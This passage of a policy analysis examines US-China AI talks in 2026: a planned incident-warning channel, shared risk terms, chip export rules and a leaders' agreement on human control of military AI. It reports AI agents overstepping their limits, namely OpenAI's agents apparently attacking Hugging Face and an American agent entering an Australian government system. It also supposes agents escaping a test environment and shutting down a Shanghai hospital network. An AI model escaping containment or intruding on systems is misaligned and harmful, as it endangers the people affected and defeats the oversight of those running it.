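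AI was seventh on the Chinese list of eight results, after drug enforcement and before the loan of two giant pandas to Atlanta. The ministry also said the two militaries would finalize a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. It did not link the memorandum to AI, although a military hotline might be the first channel anyone used if an AI system caused a dangerous accident. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but reported that analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

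The two sides disagreed about what the talks should lead to. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun wanted the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. In October, Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). A month later, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

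### Liu Chong's proposal for shared terms

Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. The dispute over "super intelligence" shows why someone might start with definitions. Paul Triolo, who had helped translate China's 2017 AI plan, expected the first talks to cover basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (one of the most advanced).

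Political content would be one of the hardest subjects, because China treats subversive speech as a matter of AI security. If a foreign chatbot spread a banned account of the Tiananmen crackdown, a Chinese official could reasonably call it an AI security incident under Chinese rules. An American official would call it free speech and refuse to send a warning. Shared terms would therefore have to exclude political content, or the channel would become a way for Beijing to complain about the output of American models.

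Beijing could accept that exclusion without giving up its own censorship. But the negotiations would show how much it wanted foreign help in protecting Party rule, as opposed to information about runaway agents. Agreed terms would also make a broken promise easier to identify, because a government could no longer claim to have understood "incident" differently.

### Working through one incident

On 17 November, two days before Trump and Xi met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents it would cover or what should happen after an alert.

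Suppose an American company is training AI agents to find security flaws. On Monday some escape the test environment. On Tuesday they reach a hospital network in Shanghai, and on Wednesday the hospital's computers stop working.

The American company first has to notice that its agents are missing and work out where they went, which may take days. In the Hugging Face case, according to OpenAI's technical report and press accounts, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been Chinese, investigators there might have spent a week looking at an attack from American servers without any explanation from Washington. The hospital's staff must also recognise that they are dealing with an intruder and not a failed update, even though their logs may be false.

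Both governments would then have to learn of the failure. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that requires major AI companies to report serious incidents. A company has reasons to wait, because an early report could bring lawsuits and an official investigation before its engineers know what happened. In China, the hospital's managers may hide the failure from the city, and the city may play it down to Beijing. This is another example of the dictator's dilemma, and it would delay the information China's leaders needed to judge whether their country was under attack.

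Someone in Washington must then decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website or other internet resource in either country, which in this example happens on Tuesday. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. That standard would not require a warning until Wednesday, too late to protect the hospital. The Australian break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce earlier warnings but also many more of them, and the other country would learn something about a company's failures from each one.

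If the Americans decide to warn Beijing, they have to disclose enough for the Chinese to act on. They would need to say that agents have escaped, which addresses the agents are using, how to recognise them and whether the company has stopped them, but not how it trained the model. If an agent got in through an unknown flaw in common software, telling China how to fix the flaw would also show its hackers how to get into every other computer that has it. China would have to reveal which systems had failed so that the company's engineers could trace the agents, and might worry that American intelligence would keep the list. Triolo thinks the channel could work even in tense periods, but only if both sides protect such information.

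Beijing also has to believe the warning, but a government that had attacked on purpose might call the attack an accident too. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and a common idea of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

Timing can help to distinguish the two. Suppose Chinese officials think it equally likely that the intrusion was deliberate or accidental. A deliberate attacker would rarely warn its victim before the victim had noticed anything, say 10 per cent of the time, while a government with a real accident might do so 80 per cent of the time. An early warning then lowers the probability of a deliberate attack to

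(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11 per cent

If Washington says nothing until China complains, its explanation is much less credible. In an invented example, an attacker might then claim an accident 70 per cent of the time and an innocent government 90 per cent of the time, so the claim would leave the probability of a deliberate attack at 44 per cent. A warning as late as OpenAI's discovery in July would be close to waiting for China to complain.

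Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes deliberate attacks using AI from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. The channel could do little about attacks that a government had ordered, since no government would report its own. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel's staff would therefore need permission to contact their president at any hour, and enough technical knowledge to recognise a false alarm.

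If the agents belonged to a Chinese company, Beijing would have to tell its main rival that a Chinese AI system was out of control. The Party would be admitting a failure of oversight, which it presents as one of its strengths, and it could not be sure that Washington would keep quiet. Its willingness to disclose the problem might be better evidence than any speech that it treats AI as a shared risk.

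### Chip rules three days before the meeting

On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences. He expected the dialogue to cover ways to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement had mentioned neither.

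Six days later the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips. Companies that could not buy the chips under existing controls had been able to rent time on them in foreign data centres. The rule restricted this remote access to AI chips and servers, and increased scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

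Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So Bessent's Treasury was tightening limits on China's access to chips while he led the talks on shared risks. The timing also had a domestic explanation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned amid allegations of Chinese espionage, which Beijing called groundless. The affair had exposed a split between Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was more willing to sell chips.

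In the 2013 race model, greater hostility can cancel the safety gained from a bigger lead. China's reaction was mild at first. Xi broke with decades of practice by welcoming Trump at the airport in Shenzhen on 18 November. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, thought Beijing was relying on Trump to stop further controls. If she is right, the warm welcome does not show that hostility between the two governments had fallen.

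### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, for the third time that year. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

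Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed on military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's general remark about human control is consistent with the agreement, but the Chinese account does not mention weapons.

Bessent also described the agreement inconsistently. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would require both navies to stop using guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. The last would allow an officer to approve the start of a war and leave every later decision to machines. TechRadar's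 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

Even the last version goes further than the Lima statement, because it applies to conventional war. But both armed forces have reasons to test its limits. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese army had sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. He thought pressure to decide quickly might lead commanders on any side to simply approve what the machine recommended. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an American command for autonomous warfare.

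Trump made his own announcement at the White House on 20 November, saying that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to accept new guardrails. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump was under pressure at home, where a series of technology outages had led him to replace his cyber director and voters in both parties had opposed the spread of data centres. He may have wanted to look careful without committing to anything.

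Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Within days, he had described AI as both a shared risk and a race. Countries can compete and still agree to safety rules, as the Americans and Soviets did with nuclear weapons. But if Trump means literally that one country will win everything, accepting any guardrail that slows America down would risk losing everything, and Beijing has to wonder how long he would keep to it.

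Bessent tried to separate competition from shared risk. He said the United States "must stay ahead", but that human control of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". He also claimed that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models, and that American companies had to stay at the frontier to defend against them. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents contradicts his claim about where attacks come from. That claim is also awkward because he is in charge of a channel that, judging by the summer's events, might often carry warnings about American models.

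Bessent expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's H200, still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few of them because China was trying to build its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the low orders are further but inconclusive evidence that Beijing does not expect superintelligence soon.

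### From Shenzhen to Miami

When the leaders arrived in Shenzhen, the two governments had not announced a separate date for the AI exchange due in November, and Xinhua's account of their meeting does not mention one. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University had told VOA that the most realistic goal for the exchange was for each side to explain how it saw the risks and what it could do about them at home.

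The leaders will probably next meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News about two weeks before the summit that Xi would come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Chips and minerals may take up much of their time. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, and the trade truce expires in January.

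The headline of Patrick (2026), *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, suggests that American officials had planned the summit partly as a backdrop for a meeting between the two presidents. Such a meeting leaves out other countries that AI accidents may affect. Australia, a G20 member, has already had an American AI agent inside a government system, but a channel between the US and China would not warn Australia about the next such incident.

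### Party rule and the reasons each side gives

Neither government has cited a threat to Party rule as a reason for the talks. Bessent has spoken of misunderstandings between the two systems, uncontrollable agents, and cyber and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. Xi has mentioned safety risks, misuse and human control.

Wang Yi came closest to linking the AI talks to Party rule after the September summit. In Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), he says that "respect" between the countries includes respecting "each country's choice of social system", which in China means accepting Party rule. But he was describing the relationship as a whole, and he separately gave the aim of the AI talks as preventing misuse. Chinese diplomats had also asked for the same respect long before chatbots became a concern.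 In November, Bessent left out "respect", perhaps by accident, and spoke of a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity".

As with China's policy documents, the omission proves little. Trump had his own reason to leave the subject out, since he would gain nothing from saying that he was helping to preserve Communist rule. China's requests are better evidence. A government that expected AGI to end its rule, whoever built it, would have reason to seek limits on the most powerful American systems. China may have sought such limits in private, but the published agreements provide only for talks and warnings and do not restrict what either country can build.
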